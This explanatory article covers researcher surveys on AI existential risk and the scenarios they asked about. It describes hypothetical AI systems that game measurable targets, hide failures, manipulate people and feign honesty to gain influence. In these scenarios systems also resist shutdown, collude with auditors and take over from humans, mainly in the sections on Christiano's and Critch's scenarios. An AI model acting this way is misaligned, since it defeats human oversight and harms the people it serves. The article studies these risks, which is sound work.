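# Surveys of AI alignment researchers on catastrophe risk and scenarios, 2020–2021

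## Who was surveyed, and why researchers wanted to know

In August 2020 Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett surveyed researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) safety and governance about how AI might cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. They published a summary as *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021). In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), asked a partly overlapping group two questions about how likely such a catastrophe was, and published the answers as *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (2021). Both surveys were small, and the people who ran them advised caution in interpreting the results. The surveys record what members of a young field believed before ChatGPT brought the subject to wide public attention in late 2022.

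The answers bear on two disputes about that field. The first is over how far the views of researchers in 2020 and 2021 differed from the best-known version of the early case for worrying about AI, in which a single system suddenly becomes far more capable than humans. Much of that early case came from MIRI, and above all from its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. The second dispute is over how researchers formed their opinions. Critics have charged that much of the field took its beliefs from its founders on trust, and a wide spread of answers looks, at first sight, like evidence against the charge.

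### The field around 2020

AI alignment research is the attempt to build AI systems that behave according to the values of a particular person, an institution or humanity as a whole. Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023) give this definition in their history of the field, *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*. Sam Clarke also worked on the 2020 survey. A system is misaligned when it pursues goals other than those its makers or users intended. Burden and colleagues give the example of a system that a company trains to maximise profit. Once the system is capable enough, falsifying the accounts in ways that no auditor can detect may raise its score more reliably than honest business does.

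AI governance research deals with the rules and institutions around the technology, such as publication norms that would keep dangerous models from spreading. It attracted political scientists and other social scientists, partly because people increasingly recognized that a technically sound AI system could still contribute to a disaster, for instance if someone used it to do harm.

Few people did either kind of work. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) cites a figure of about 50 people worldwide in full-time technical AI safety research in 2020. State of AI (2021), an annual review of AI research and industry, counted fewer than 100 alignment researchers across seven leading organisations, excluding those working on nearer-term problems. The 2022 estimate was roughly 300 technical and 100 non-technical researchers, with a range of 140 to 761 for the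 total. The range is wide largely because people disagree about whom to count. One reader, for example, objected that a Washington think tank credited with ten safety researchers had far fewer. The careers charity 80,000 Hours, in *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, estimated that around $50 million was spent on reducing the worst risks from AI in 2020, compared with billions on making AI more capable. By a similar count, the field had grown to about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, while 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems* gives a looser figure of "a few thousand people" focused on the most important challenges from AI.

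Clarke, Carlier and Schuett wrote to 135 people, and Bensinger to about 117. Each list probably included a large share of the people who did this work for a living. With lists this small, an office of fifteen people could noticeably shift an average, so it matters which offices each list included.

### The organisations

Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The institute first aimed to build safe advanced AI and only later turned to the dangers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought AI risk to a wide audience just as deep learning, the training of large neural networks, was starting to produce striking results. Burden and colleagues credit the combination of the book and these results with the inflow of talent and funding that followed. By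 the time of the 2020 survey, OpenAI had introduced GPT-3, a language model that could write essays and hold a conversation but reasoned unreliably.

The table shows whom each survey reached.

| Organisation | What it was at the time | 2020 survey | 2021 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Yudkowsky's institute; mathematical work on alignment | yes | yes |
| FHI | Bostrom's institute at Oxford; existential risk in general | yes | yes |
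| Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) | Academic alignment group at Berkeley | yes | yes |
| Open Philanthropy | Grant-making body and a major funder of the field | yes | yes |
| OpenAI | AI developer with its own safety researchers | no | yes, with recent leavers |
| DeepMind | AI developer owned by Google, with an alignment team | no | yes |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) | Think tank on technology and national security | yes | no |
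| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) | Research centre at Cambridge | yes | no |
| Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) | Research group on futures with vast suffering | yes | no |
| AI Impacts | Small group that studied the pace of AI progress | yes | no |
| Future of Life Institute (FLI) | Non-profit for policy and building up the field | yes | no |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) | Think tank on many kinds of catastrophe | yes | no |
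| Mila | Machine-learning institute in Montreal | yes | no |
| Partnership on AI (PAI) | Membership body of companies and non-profits | yes | no |

The 2020 team also wrote to some independent researchers. Only four organisations appear on both lists. The 2020 list also included organisations that worked on governance or studied catastrophes in general, while Bensinger's included companies that were building the most advanced systems.

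Researchers at MIRI thought alignment was very difficult, especially for deep learning, where engineers could already train systems far more complex than any they understood. They hoped instead for a rigorous mathematical account of what intelligence is and how to align it, whereas researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind experimented directly on neural networks.

Several people left OpenAI between the two surveys. *Timeline of AI safety* records that Dario and Daniela Amodei and several others left in late 2020 or early 2021 and started Anthropic, and that Paul Christiano left at about the same time and started the Alignment Research Center. Christiano had written the essay behind two of the five scenarios in the 2020 survey. Bensinger contacted people who had recently left OpenAI as a separate group, mostly at the suggestion of Beth Barnes, who was still there. He wrote directly to them and to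 MIRI's research team. For OpenAI, FHI, DeepMind, CHAI and Open Philanthropy, he asked a representative to forward the questions to everyone there who researched long-term AI topics or had done a lot of such work.

Open Philanthropy funded some of the other organisations on the lists. It launched CSET in 2019 with a five-year grant of $55 million and also made grants to MIRI, according to *Timeline of AI safety*. Bensinger had at first planned to survey only technical researchers and leave Open Philanthropy out, but Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, persuaded him to include it, along with people who worked on strategy and forecasting.

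### The terms in the questions

The 2020 team used Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe, which covers both the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life and the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. A worldwide tyranny that no one could ever overthrow would qualify even if it killed no one, but a war that killed half of humanity would not if the survivors could rebuild. Bensinger avoided the term in his questions and asked about the chance that the value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been". He meant nearly the same thing, though a reader might take his wording to include a fairly pleasant future that still falls far short of what was possible.

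Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and could start an "intelligence explosion". In a fast takeoff (also called "hard" or "discontinuous"), capability jumps too suddenly for society to respond. For example, a laboratory's system might go from matching a competent engineer to outclassing every human institution within days or weeks. In a continuous takeoff, slightly weaker systems come first, so businesses and governments already have experience with similar systems when a more capable one arrives. Many writers call this a "slow" takeoff, which is misleading because it may last only a few years. Burden and colleagues point out that continuous progress could still look very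 fast to those living through it.

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing on the assumption that another has happened. For a scenario S and an AI catastrophe C,

P(S given C) = P(S and C) / P(C).

When the 2020 team asked about scenarios, they asked how likely each one was if AI caused an existential catastrophe, whereas Bensinger asked for the unconditional probability of catastrophe. The 2020 team's conditional probabilities don't measure how worried a respondent was. For example, a researcher who sees a 10% chance of catastrophe and a 5% chance of catastrophe through war would put the conditional probability of war at 50%. So would a researcher who gives 80% to catastrophe and 40% to catastrophe through war, despite thinking catastrophe is eight times as likely.

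### Why the researchers asked

Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes two earlier surveys of AI experts. Müller and Bostrom questioned 550 people in 2012–2014, and Grace and colleagues questioned 1,634 in 2016–2017. Both teams surveyed AI researchers from across the field, many of whom had given the danger little thought, and the most sceptical might not have replied. They also asked about very bad outcomes in general, but not in any detail about how these outcomes would come about.

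Bostrom and Yudkowsky had described the original scenarios. Critics had since found fault with them, and other writers had proposed alternatives, but mostly in blog posts that were less detailed than a book and not peer reviewed. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett wrote that it was "no longer clear which AI risk scenarios experts find most plausible". They thought this mattered for two reasons. Working out a scenario properly takes a long time, and nobody could tell which ones deserved the effort. The opinions of leading researchers would also influence everyone else in the community, so the full range of those opinions ought to be public. The second reason gives the field's critics some support, because it assumes that people further from the centre of the field follow the opinions of people nearer to it. The project grew out of the AI Safety Camp, a programme for newcomers to the field, and a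 summer fellowship at FHI.

Bensinger had a narrower aim, which was to test a prediction he had made in 2017 after private discussions with researchers. He had predicted that at least 80% of the safety staff at five organisations (MIRI, FHI, CHAI, OpenAI and DeepMind) would give a probability above 10% that researchers would fail to solve one or more technical safety problems and that the future would permanently lose a great deal of its value as a result. He repeated the prediction in 2021 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as possible with limited resources. He was responding to a report in which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated a risk of about 5% by 2070 from AI systems that seek power. Bensinger thought the figure far too low. He also complained that effective altruists kept publishing low numbers, which gave readers too mild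 an idea of what specialists believed. 80,000 Hours, for instance, had put the risk of a severe catastrophe within a century at between 1% and 10%. Another participant doubted the 80% claim and offered to bet against it. Bensinger had been considering a survey for a while, and the exchange persuaded him to go ahead.

He was testing his own claim about his colleagues, some of whom had followed the argument and knew his position. He acknowledged this when he published. The 2020 team was not testing a single prediction of its own, and its questionnaire was broader and longer.

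Written records of researchers' opinions remained scarce after both surveys. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) is based on interviews with researchers between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer asked them to answer from their own model of the world and avoid deferring to others, which neither earlier questionnaire had done in its main questions. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) returned to the broader group of AI experts to look for the sources of their disagreement ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe).

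The earlier survey was published second. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett collected their answers in August 2020 and then spent most of a year on analysis and drafts. Bensinger's survey ran from 3 to 26 May 2021, though some people did not receive it until the 17th. On 28 May he posted his methods without the results, in *Predict responses to the “existential risk from AI” survey* (2021), so that readers could make forecasts first. The results followed on 1 June. The summary of the 2020 survey came out on 8 June, so nobody who answered either questionnaire had seen the published results of the other.

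## The rival accounts of how AI could cause a catastrophe

The 2020 team asked respondents about five scenarios that other writers had described. One goes back to Yudkowsky and Bostrom, and two to Christiano. In the other two, war and deliberate misuse, people do the damage with AI's help. The people who proposed the scenarios disagreed about how suddenly AI would improve and whether one system or many would end up in control.

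### A brain in a box

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued in a long series of blog posts over whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own abilities very quickly. They called such rapid self-improvement "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and a transcript of a live debate from June 2011. In the live debate, Yudkowsky gave the best-known summary of his view, picturing a "brain in a box in a basement", a phrase he had borrowed from someone else, though *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, a critical essay on his forecasting record, places the summary in 2008.

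*Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate* describes a scenario that begins with a programming team much like the small groups then working on general AI. The team has some deep new insights, combines them with other scientists' published work, and works in private for a while until it produces an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. The AI makes itself a little better at programming and uses the added skill to find further improvements. It soon surpasses everyone at every kind of intellectual work, while the outside world still looks much as it did when the project began and nobody has anything that could compete with the system or stop it.

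Whether this ends in catastrophe depends on the system's goals. If its makers had trained it to maximise production, for example, it would have reason to take the land, energy and materials that people need to live. It would probably understand that its makers wanted something else, but that would not make it adopt their wishes. Yudkowsky worried more about an AI that ends up with a more or less random goal than about one that faithfully pursues a badly chosen goal. Both would probably have much the same outcome for humans.

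He had several reasons for thinking a small team could do it. The brain's design seemed to him not very complicated compared with an operating system such as Windows Vista. He guessed that researchers needed about ten more insights as large as the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality. He also expected a working AI to be much faster than a brain. His laptop ran at about two billion cycles a second and the brain at about two hundred, so a program that thought like a person but a million times faster would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds. Finally, he pointed to evolution, where a modest change to a brain much like a chimpanzee's produced a species that does science. Christiano later replied that natural selection had never favoured usefulness in chimpanzees, whereas engineers will aim for it directly.

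The argument depends most on feedback. People can't rewrite their own brains, but an AI could test which of its mental processes work best and change them. Yudkowsky compared this to a nuclear pile going critical. If each improvement leads on average to k further improvements of the same size, one initial improvement yields in total

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 / (1 − k)

as long as k is below 1. At k = 0.9 the total is ten, and at k = 0.99 it is a hundred. Once k reaches 1 the sum has no limit. A small change in the system's ability near that threshold could therefore make an enormous difference to what follows.

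Hanson answered with an imaginary company, UberTool, which owns a set of tools for improving tools. UberTool keeps its improvements to itself and repeats the process until its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. An investor would want strong evidence before believing in such a plan, and Hanson saw the work of the engineer Douglas Engelbart as a test of it. Engelbart recognised by 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and he led a team that introduced the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team still lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed without having displaced much. Hanson concluded that effective tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

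Yudkowsky attributed Engelbart's failure to weak "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own growth. Engelbart's tools helped his team but did not change their brains. Yudkowsky and Hanson agreed that a leader pulls further ahead when quality depends on a few crucial choices, and that information leaks help others catch up. They disagreed about which of these conditions would hold for AI. *Debating Yudkowsky*, Hanson's account of the 2011 event, reports that the audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 beforehand and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. Hanson gave his win little weight on the grounds that contrarians usually win such debates.

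The cheap, secret project in a basement is the part of Yudkowsky's scenario that has held up worst. He expected the first working AI to run on a two-gigahertz processor. Progress since then has depended on huge amounts of computing power and data, as *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* points out, and Hanson had argued at the time that Yudkowsky underrated both. This reliance on computing power and data is strong evidence against a basement project. It is weaker evidence against a sudden jump, because a company with large data centres could also cross a threshold before its rivals, and Yudkowsky maintained in 2021 that deep learning had advanced even faster than he had argued in his debate with Hanson. When Hanson pressed him on the size of the jump, Yudkowsky thought it plausible that economic output could grow by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week, once the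 AI had developed the right nanotechnology. The same essay finds his reasons far too weak for so extreme a forecast.

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at FHI, raised a further objection, about the system's goals, in an interview published a month before the 2020 survey (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris 2020, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*). In the classic examples, a machine gets human preferences wrong because they are too subtle for anyone to write down. Garfinkel pointed out that engineers already train systems to recognise faces and fly helicopters without being able to specify either skill precisely. This weakens the claim that an AI would misunderstand its makers, but it has less force against the version in which the AI understands them well and has acquired some other goal.

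*Lossy self-improvement*, a recent essay, observes that AI tools are abruptly changing engineering and research jobs and making AI research easier in many ways, but argues that this does not lead to a fast takeoff. Some people who still expect a sudden jump think it will come from a future kind of AI. They believe it would take very little extra research to get from that AI's first impressive results to ability far beyond that of humans.

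Readers often remember Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as a book about the basement scenario, but it describes many others. One chapter deals with worlds in which large numbers of digital minds compete and none is in charge. Bostrom also allowed for different speeds. In his terms, as AI Impacts, the research group, quotes them, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. He reasoned about speed with a ratio:

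rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the difficulty of improving it further. The "crossover" is the point at which the system itself begins to supply most of the effort. If effort rises in proportion to the system's intelligence while the difficulty stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If the difficulty rises fast enough, growth slows. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to this part of the book, reconstructs Bostrom's conclusion as a transition from human-level AI to superintelligence within "minutes to years". The guide's author was most doubtful about the step from human level to the crossover. The upper end of Bostrom's range is much closer to Christiano's view than the basement scenario is.

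### Continuous takeoff

Christiano set out the main alternative in *Takeoff speeds* (February 2018). *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes him as Hanson's successor on the gradual side of the debate, though he still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three. Christiano proposed a test based on world economic output, in which takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At 3% annual growth, doubling takes about 23 years. Doubling in four years requires about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. In the fast takeoff he was arguing against, annual growth goes from 3% to 3,000% without a period at around 30% in between.

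Christiano expected AI that was "merely very powerful", which might raise economic growth to 50% a year, to arrive before AI that was incredibly powerful. He thought the gap between the two would probably last years, not months or decades, which makes it a moderate takeoff by Bostrom's definitions. Christiano also pointed out that a slow takeoff, as he defined it, brings large effects sooner, because weaker systems transform the economy before the strongest ones exist. People who expect a slow takeoff should therefore plan for a world already in upheaval, while those who expect a fast one should plan for a world that looks fairly normal until one project is about to take control.

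Christiano's strongest argument is economic. If a company could raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, another company could have raised half as much six months earlier to train one that would merely transform the world, and made extraordinary profits in the meantime. Investors who see valuable AI coming would not pass up that opportunity. A project could leap from irrelevance to dominance only if AI were of little use without some missing ingredient and overwhelmingly powerful with it. Christiano thought such ingredients were historically rare, and that earlier successes in AI had depended relatively little on single key insights. He applied the same reasoning to self-improvement, arguing that an AI that is mediocre at improving itself should come before one that is great at it.

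When Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about the essay in 2021, Yudkowsky objected that a precursor with 95% of a technology need not have even 10% of its effect. The investment argument does assume that the half-price system would already be worth a great deal. Somebody will build and sell the intermediate systems if usefulness rises smoothly with spending, but investors may have nothing to buy until very late in development if an AI becomes useful only above some threshold.

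A continuous takeoff would give people some warning. Garfinkel, in his interview with Lempel and colleagues, thought that relatively competent systems would make mistakes with limited consequences before anyone depended on systems whose mistakes could destroy the world. Researchers would then know which safety problems they faced, and governments would have time to set up institutions. He compared this to climate change, which the world is handling badly but would be handling far worse if it had happened overnight.

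A continuous takeoff could leave several extremely capable systems in the world at once. In the basement scenario, a well-designed AI only has to stop people from building a dangerous one. In a continuous takeoff, it may have to compete with dangerous ones already in operation, without giving up the restrictions that keep it safe. Christiano agreed that neither case was strictly easier and that some safety plans would work in only one of them.

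### What failure looks like

In a later essay, *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano gave a two-part account of how catastrophe could follow from a continuous takeoff. He expected AI to be in wide use by the time of the disaster, and he doubted that it would involve a single malicious system taking its creators by surprise.

The easy-to-measure-goals scenario, part 1, starts from a limitation of trial and error, which works only when results can be measured quickly. A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and count which ones work. But no quick measurement shows how well someone has helped Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice. Machine learning lets people search through an enormous number of strategies, but only for measurable goals.

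Suppose a city trains a system to lower reported crime. At first the system may find better patrol routes, which reduce actual crime as well as reports. But reports also fall when victims stop reporting crimes because they have lost faith in the police, and a wide enough search will find ways to cause this. Officials notice, change the scoring to penalise discouraged complaints, and start measuring how safe residents feel. A more capable system then improves the new scores by hiding police failures and manipulating residents into feeling safe. Eventually the figures become too complicated for officials to check, so they use other AI systems to check them, and those systems also learn from measurable targets.

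*What failure looks like* extends the pattern to the rest of society. Companies increasingly profit by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Investors who want to improve the world with their wealth have advisers who only persuade them that they are doing so. Countries that hold back fall behind economically and militarily. Many people vaguely sense that something has gone wrong, but for a while they are also getting richer. Reasonable people can argue over whether the AI systems' purposes are any worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone badly wrong.

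Christiano doubted that people could reverse the process once they understood it. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he compared the AI systems to 100 billion employees to whom humanity has delegated its work. By then, humans would have no other way to get the work done, and the system as a whole would be powerful enough to stop them from taking it back. Almost everyone "doing anything in the world" would also oppose the change, because nearly all of them would be AI systems.

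Much of the scenario's plausibility comes from how institutions already chase measurable targets at the expense of what they care about. Hanson challenged it on this point in a reply to the essay. Economists have long studied what happens when one party hires another to act for it, and he did not think their work suggested that agents serve their employers worse as they become more intelligent. Alexis Carlier, who was later part of the 2020 team, reviewed that research with Tom Davidson and found that it neither contradicted Christiano's story nor provided much evidence about it. Economic models usually assume that employer and agent have fairly similar abilities, so they offer little guidance on agents that can mislead everyone who checks their work.

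The outcome also may not be bad enough to count as an existential catastrophe. In the essay's scenario, humanity may survive, and human values remain one force among many as civilisation spreads through the stars. People who think this would lose most of the future's value will call it an existential catastrophe, while others may consider it disappointing but tolerable. In 2025 several writers took up closely related worries under the name "gradual disempowerment".

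In the influence-seeking scenario, part 2, AI systems pursue influence for ends of their own. Training tries out a vast number of "policies", or ways of deciding what to do, and keeps the ones that score well. Once some of these policies include a detailed understanding of the world, a policy that aims at influence will score well too, because a system gains trust and wider use by performing well. Testing for good behaviour may not help, because if developers give more power to systems that seem honest and helpful, a system that seeks power will do best by seeming so.

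Christiano was unsure how often training would produce such systems. He found it very plausible that this would happen by default, and possible but less likely that it would happen almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it. He worried because many different goals make influence useful, whereas the intended goal is a narrow target. He was somewhat reassured that training modifies successful policies bit by bit, so it might arrive at roughly the right goal before a system was sophisticated enough to benefit from pretending to have it.

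Garfinkel criticised arguments that count possible designs in this way. Most combinations of open and closed windows on an airliner have at least one window open, but that is no reason to predict that airliners will fly with open windows, because engineers do not choose designs at random. The likelihood of a harmful design depends on whether the development process favours harmless ones. Christiano's argument partly answers this criticism, because the process he described rewards good scores, and an influence-seeking system can score as well as a harmless one. Resolving the disagreement therefore depends on whether developers can find a test that distinguishes the two.

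At first, the influence-seeking systems make themselves useful and give sound advice. Occasionally one fails badly. An automated company might steal its investors' money, or a law enforcement system might seize resources to prevent its own shutdown. People understand the danger in general but find it hard to measure, and protection is expensive. If people are good at catching small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would alarm them enough to act. This answers part of Garfinkel's case for gradual progress, because repairs that hide the symptoms of a problem also remove warnings of it.

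Society eventually reaches a point where it could not recover if many automated systems failed together. The systems then have less reason to keep cooperating, since what matters to them is who holds influence after the collapse. A war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack could start a cascade, in which the first failures create conditions that other systems never met in training. Control could also be lost more quietly, with military leaders giving an order and finding that nobody carries it out. In either case, the loss is sudden even though AI improved gradually for years, so a researcher who rejected fast takeoff could still expect an abrupt catastrophe.

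Christiano treated the speed of progress as a matter of degree. He wrote that if takeoff were fast enough, his expectations would look more like the stereotype of an AI catastrophe, because the same failures would happen inside one laboratory before AI had spread through the economy. Garfinkel was more sympathetic to the newer scenarios than to the classic arguments, but he did not think "a couple of blog posts" could justify moving millions of dollars and many careers into the field.

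### War and misuse

In the remaining two scenarios, AI systems may do exactly what their operators want. The political scientist Allan Dafoe discussed war between great powers in his 2018 research agenda for AI governance. Advanced AI might give a large advantage to whichever side attacked first. A government might also attack because it expected a rival's AI to leave it helpless within a few years. For example, a country that feared a rival would learn to track its missile submarines would have a reason to act before that happened. Automated forces could also escalate a crisis faster than leaders could follow.

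One reason to take the scenario of a war worsened by AI seriously is that it doesn't require a mistake in the design of any AI. But it is hard to show that AI made the difference, since states fought devastating wars and built enormous nuclear arsenals without it. Most wars, even terrible ones, would also fall short of an existential catastrophe.

In 2016, Holden Karnofsky, then head of Open Philanthropy, described how AI could be misused. It could speed up the invention of extremely powerful technologies, which an authoritarian government or a terrorist group could use to cause lasting or even permanent harm. For instance, a dictator with loyal automated police and soldiers would no longer depend on human officers who might refuse to fire on a crowd. A group with far better AI than everyone else would be much more dangerous than one of many groups with similar systems, since some of the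 others would be working on defence.

These scenarios overlap with Christiano's, so two researchers could imagine the same events and give them different names. A war could set off a cascade of automation failures. Christiano also expected that the collapse might be hard to tell apart from an ordinary conflict, because many humans would probably side with the AI systems. He thought the main difference would appear afterwards, when the survivors were left with powerful influence-seeking systems that they could not get rid of.

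### Speed and the number of systems

By 2021 writers had proposed so many scenarios that even specialists found it hard to say how they differed. Sam Clarke, one of the 2020 team, and Sammy Martin compared seven of them that year. They considered only AI takeover, not war or misuse. In a takeover, AI systems with goals that are undesirable by human standards make the most consequential decisions about the future. The seven were the basement scenario, the two parts of *What failure looks like*, a later story by Christiano, two by the AI researcher Andrew Critch and one by Daniel Kokotajlo, also an AI researcher.

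Clarke and Martin distinguished AI takeover scenarios by three variables: speed, polarity and type of misalignment. Speed refers to whether AI capability jumps suddenly. Polarity is the number of systems that take over, either one ("unipolar") or several ("multipolar"). Misalignment is "outer" when the training objective itself is wrong, as when a city rewards a system for low crime reports and the system learns to pursue exactly that. It is "inner" when the system learns a goal other than the training objective, such as avoiding shutdown.

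| Scenario | Author | Sudden jump? | Who takes over | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box | Yudkowsky, Bostrom | yes | one system | outer or inner |
| Flash economy | Critch | yes | several systems | outer |
| *What failure looks like*, part 1 | Christiano | no | many systems | outer |
| Another (outer) alignment failure story | Christiano | no | many systems | outer |
| Production web | Critch | no | many systems | outer |
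| *What failure looks like*, part 2 | Christiano | no | many systems | inner |
| Soft takeoff leading to decisive strategic advantage | Kokotajlo | no | one system | outer or inner |

In Critch's "flash economy", a fast takeoff produces many powers, although people often assume that a fast takeoff would produce a single winner and a slow one would produce many powers. After a breakthrough, several systems become superintelligent over a few months, which leaves enough time for the new capabilities to spread from one system to others. The systems agree to divide the Earth and the space above it into sectors to avoid fighting. Each runs a large share of some industry, such as construction or electricity, with the goal of maximising production and exchange. In the first year many people receive free housing and food. By the second year humanity depends on the machine economy and can no longer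 resist it. The systems gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which they do not need, until humans cannot survive.

Kokotajlo described the opposite combination in August 2019. In this scenario, AI improves quickly but without a jump, and many systems work across the economy, each with some incentive to obey the authorities. One of them then buys more computing hardware and invests more in improving itself. Its research gets better and its lead grows until it gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to defeat all opposition. The outcome resembles that of the basement scenario, but in a world that AI has already transformed.

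Whether a lead can grow like this depends on how quickly competitors can copy. If AI lets researchers make a century's progress in a year, a one-year lead might be equivalent to a hundred-year lead at the old rate. But if everything speeds up equally, including the spread of ideas, a one-year lead becomes as hard to gain as a hundred-year lead is today. Clarke and Martin expected the truth to lie between these extremes. They thought a faster takeoff makes a single winner more likely, though by a very uncertain amount, because the spread of ideas depends partly on human institutions, which do not speed up as much as AI development. The present market fits neither pattern neatly. *Lossy self-improvement* describes two or three laboratories consolidating into an oligopoly with the best models and the resources to build the next ones.

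The type of misalignment affects how soon humans lose control. Clarke and Martin compared a training objective to a window of sensors and human feedback through which an AI system views the world. In part 1 of *What failure looks like*, the window is wide and clear, so the systems have to keep the world looking good in many respects, and there may be an even chance that they leave some humans alone. In Christiano's later story, the window is narrower. A factory might collude with its auditors to report nonexistent revenue, and engineers respond by adding sensors or penalties. Eventually the systems find it easier to seize the sensors and kill or disempower anyone who interferes. Critch's "production web" rewards only output, regardless of human approval. In part 2 of *What failure looks like*, the systems have no lasting reason to keep the world looking good, so they can act as soon as they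 can prevent humans from taking back control.

The 2020 survey's "Superintelligence" scenario combined a sudden jump in capability with a single dominant system. Critch and Kokotajlo had imagined one happening without the other, but a respondent who expected that had no obvious option except "other".

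## The 2020 survey: which catastrophe researchers expected

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked researchers to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate how likely each of the five scenarios was to have been the cause. The median estimates were almost the same for all five, but individual researchers disagreed widely, and most had little confidence in their answers.

### How the team built the questionnaire

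The team wrote to 135 people, and 75 (56%) replied. The team wanted people who had taken time to form their own views about existential risk from AI. They also asked the organisations on their list to recommend independent researchers.

Clarke described how the team prepared the survey in *Lessons learned running the Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021). The team held about ten calls, each with a tester who filled in a draft and said aloud whatever seemed confusing. Testers were good at finding problems but not at fixing them. Several times the team made a change that one tester wanted, and the next tester asked for the old version back. One such change concerned whether the scenarios should be mutually exclusive, so that no catastrophe would fit more than one. The most useful testers were people the team also wanted as respondents, and the field had few of them.

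Respondents picked their probabilities from a list. Clarke chose this format, arguing that people reason poorly about very small probabilities when they have to supply the number themselves, and that sliders take about twice as long and people are tempted to move them from the starting position. For the overall chance of an AI catastrophe, the list ran from 0.0001% to 100%, and fourteen of its options were below 10%.

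The team also told respondents not to give an estimate for any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour. The rule kept out first reactions, but it means the figures for a given scenario may come from fewer than 75 people. The rule may also have raised some figures. *Lessons learned running the Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* points out, about screening questions in general, that people who have thought longer about a scenario are likely to take it more seriously.

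### What each option meant

The team defined an AI catastrophe broadly, as any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. This includes an AI system wiping out humanity, but also a future in which humanity survives and uses AI so badly that it permanently falls far short of its potential. It even includes a nuclear war that a well-designed AI would have prevented if people had built one in time.

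Within that definition, respondents divided their probability among six options. The table paraphrases the descriptions they read, and *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* gives the original wording.

| Option | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | A single AI system with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes able to dominate the whole world. The future then contains very little of what people value. |
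| Influence-seeking | Developers accidentally train multiple AI systems to seek influence. Once the systems are capable enough, they fail catastrophically, and humans die out or permanently lose all influence over the future. |
| Easy-to-measure goals | AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of the ones people care about, and humans permanently lose some influence over the future. Cases that also involve "Superintelligence" or influence-seeking do not count. |
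| War | Humans fight a war that AI has made worse, and their deliberate actions, such as the use of nuclear or AI-enabled weapons, bring about the catastrophe. It would not have happened without the developments in AI. |
| Misuse | One or more people or groups intentionally misuse AI. Misuse in a war that would not have occurred without AI does not count. |
| Other | Anything else. |

Suppose AI helps someone design a virus that kills everyone. If a terrorist group releases the virus, the catastrophe counts as misuse. If a government releases it in a war that began over AI, the catastrophe counts as war. If the war would have happened anyway, the case seems to fit both misuse and war. If several influence-seeking AI systems release the virus for their own purposes, the catastrophe counts as influence-seeking.

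The descriptions also differ in how much influence over the future humans lose. They lose all of it in the influence-seeking scenario but only some of it in the easy-to-measure-goals scenario, so respondents who thought a partial loss tolerable had reason to give the latter a low probability.

### Nearly equal medians

The main results were as follows.

| Result | Figure |
|---|---|
| Median for each of the five named scenarios | 10% to 12.5% |
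| Median for "other" | 20% |
| Mean for each of the five named scenarios | 15% to 18% |
| Mean for "other" | 25% |
| Lower and upper quartiles for "Superintelligence" | 5% and 20% |
| Median total for the three AI takeover scenarios | 50% |
| Median confidence, on a scale from 0 to 6 | 2 |

The six medians add up to between 70% and 82.5%, although the options are meant to cover every possibility. Medians need not add up to 100%, because the middle answer to each question may come from a different person. The means are higher because a few very large answers raise a mean much more than a median.

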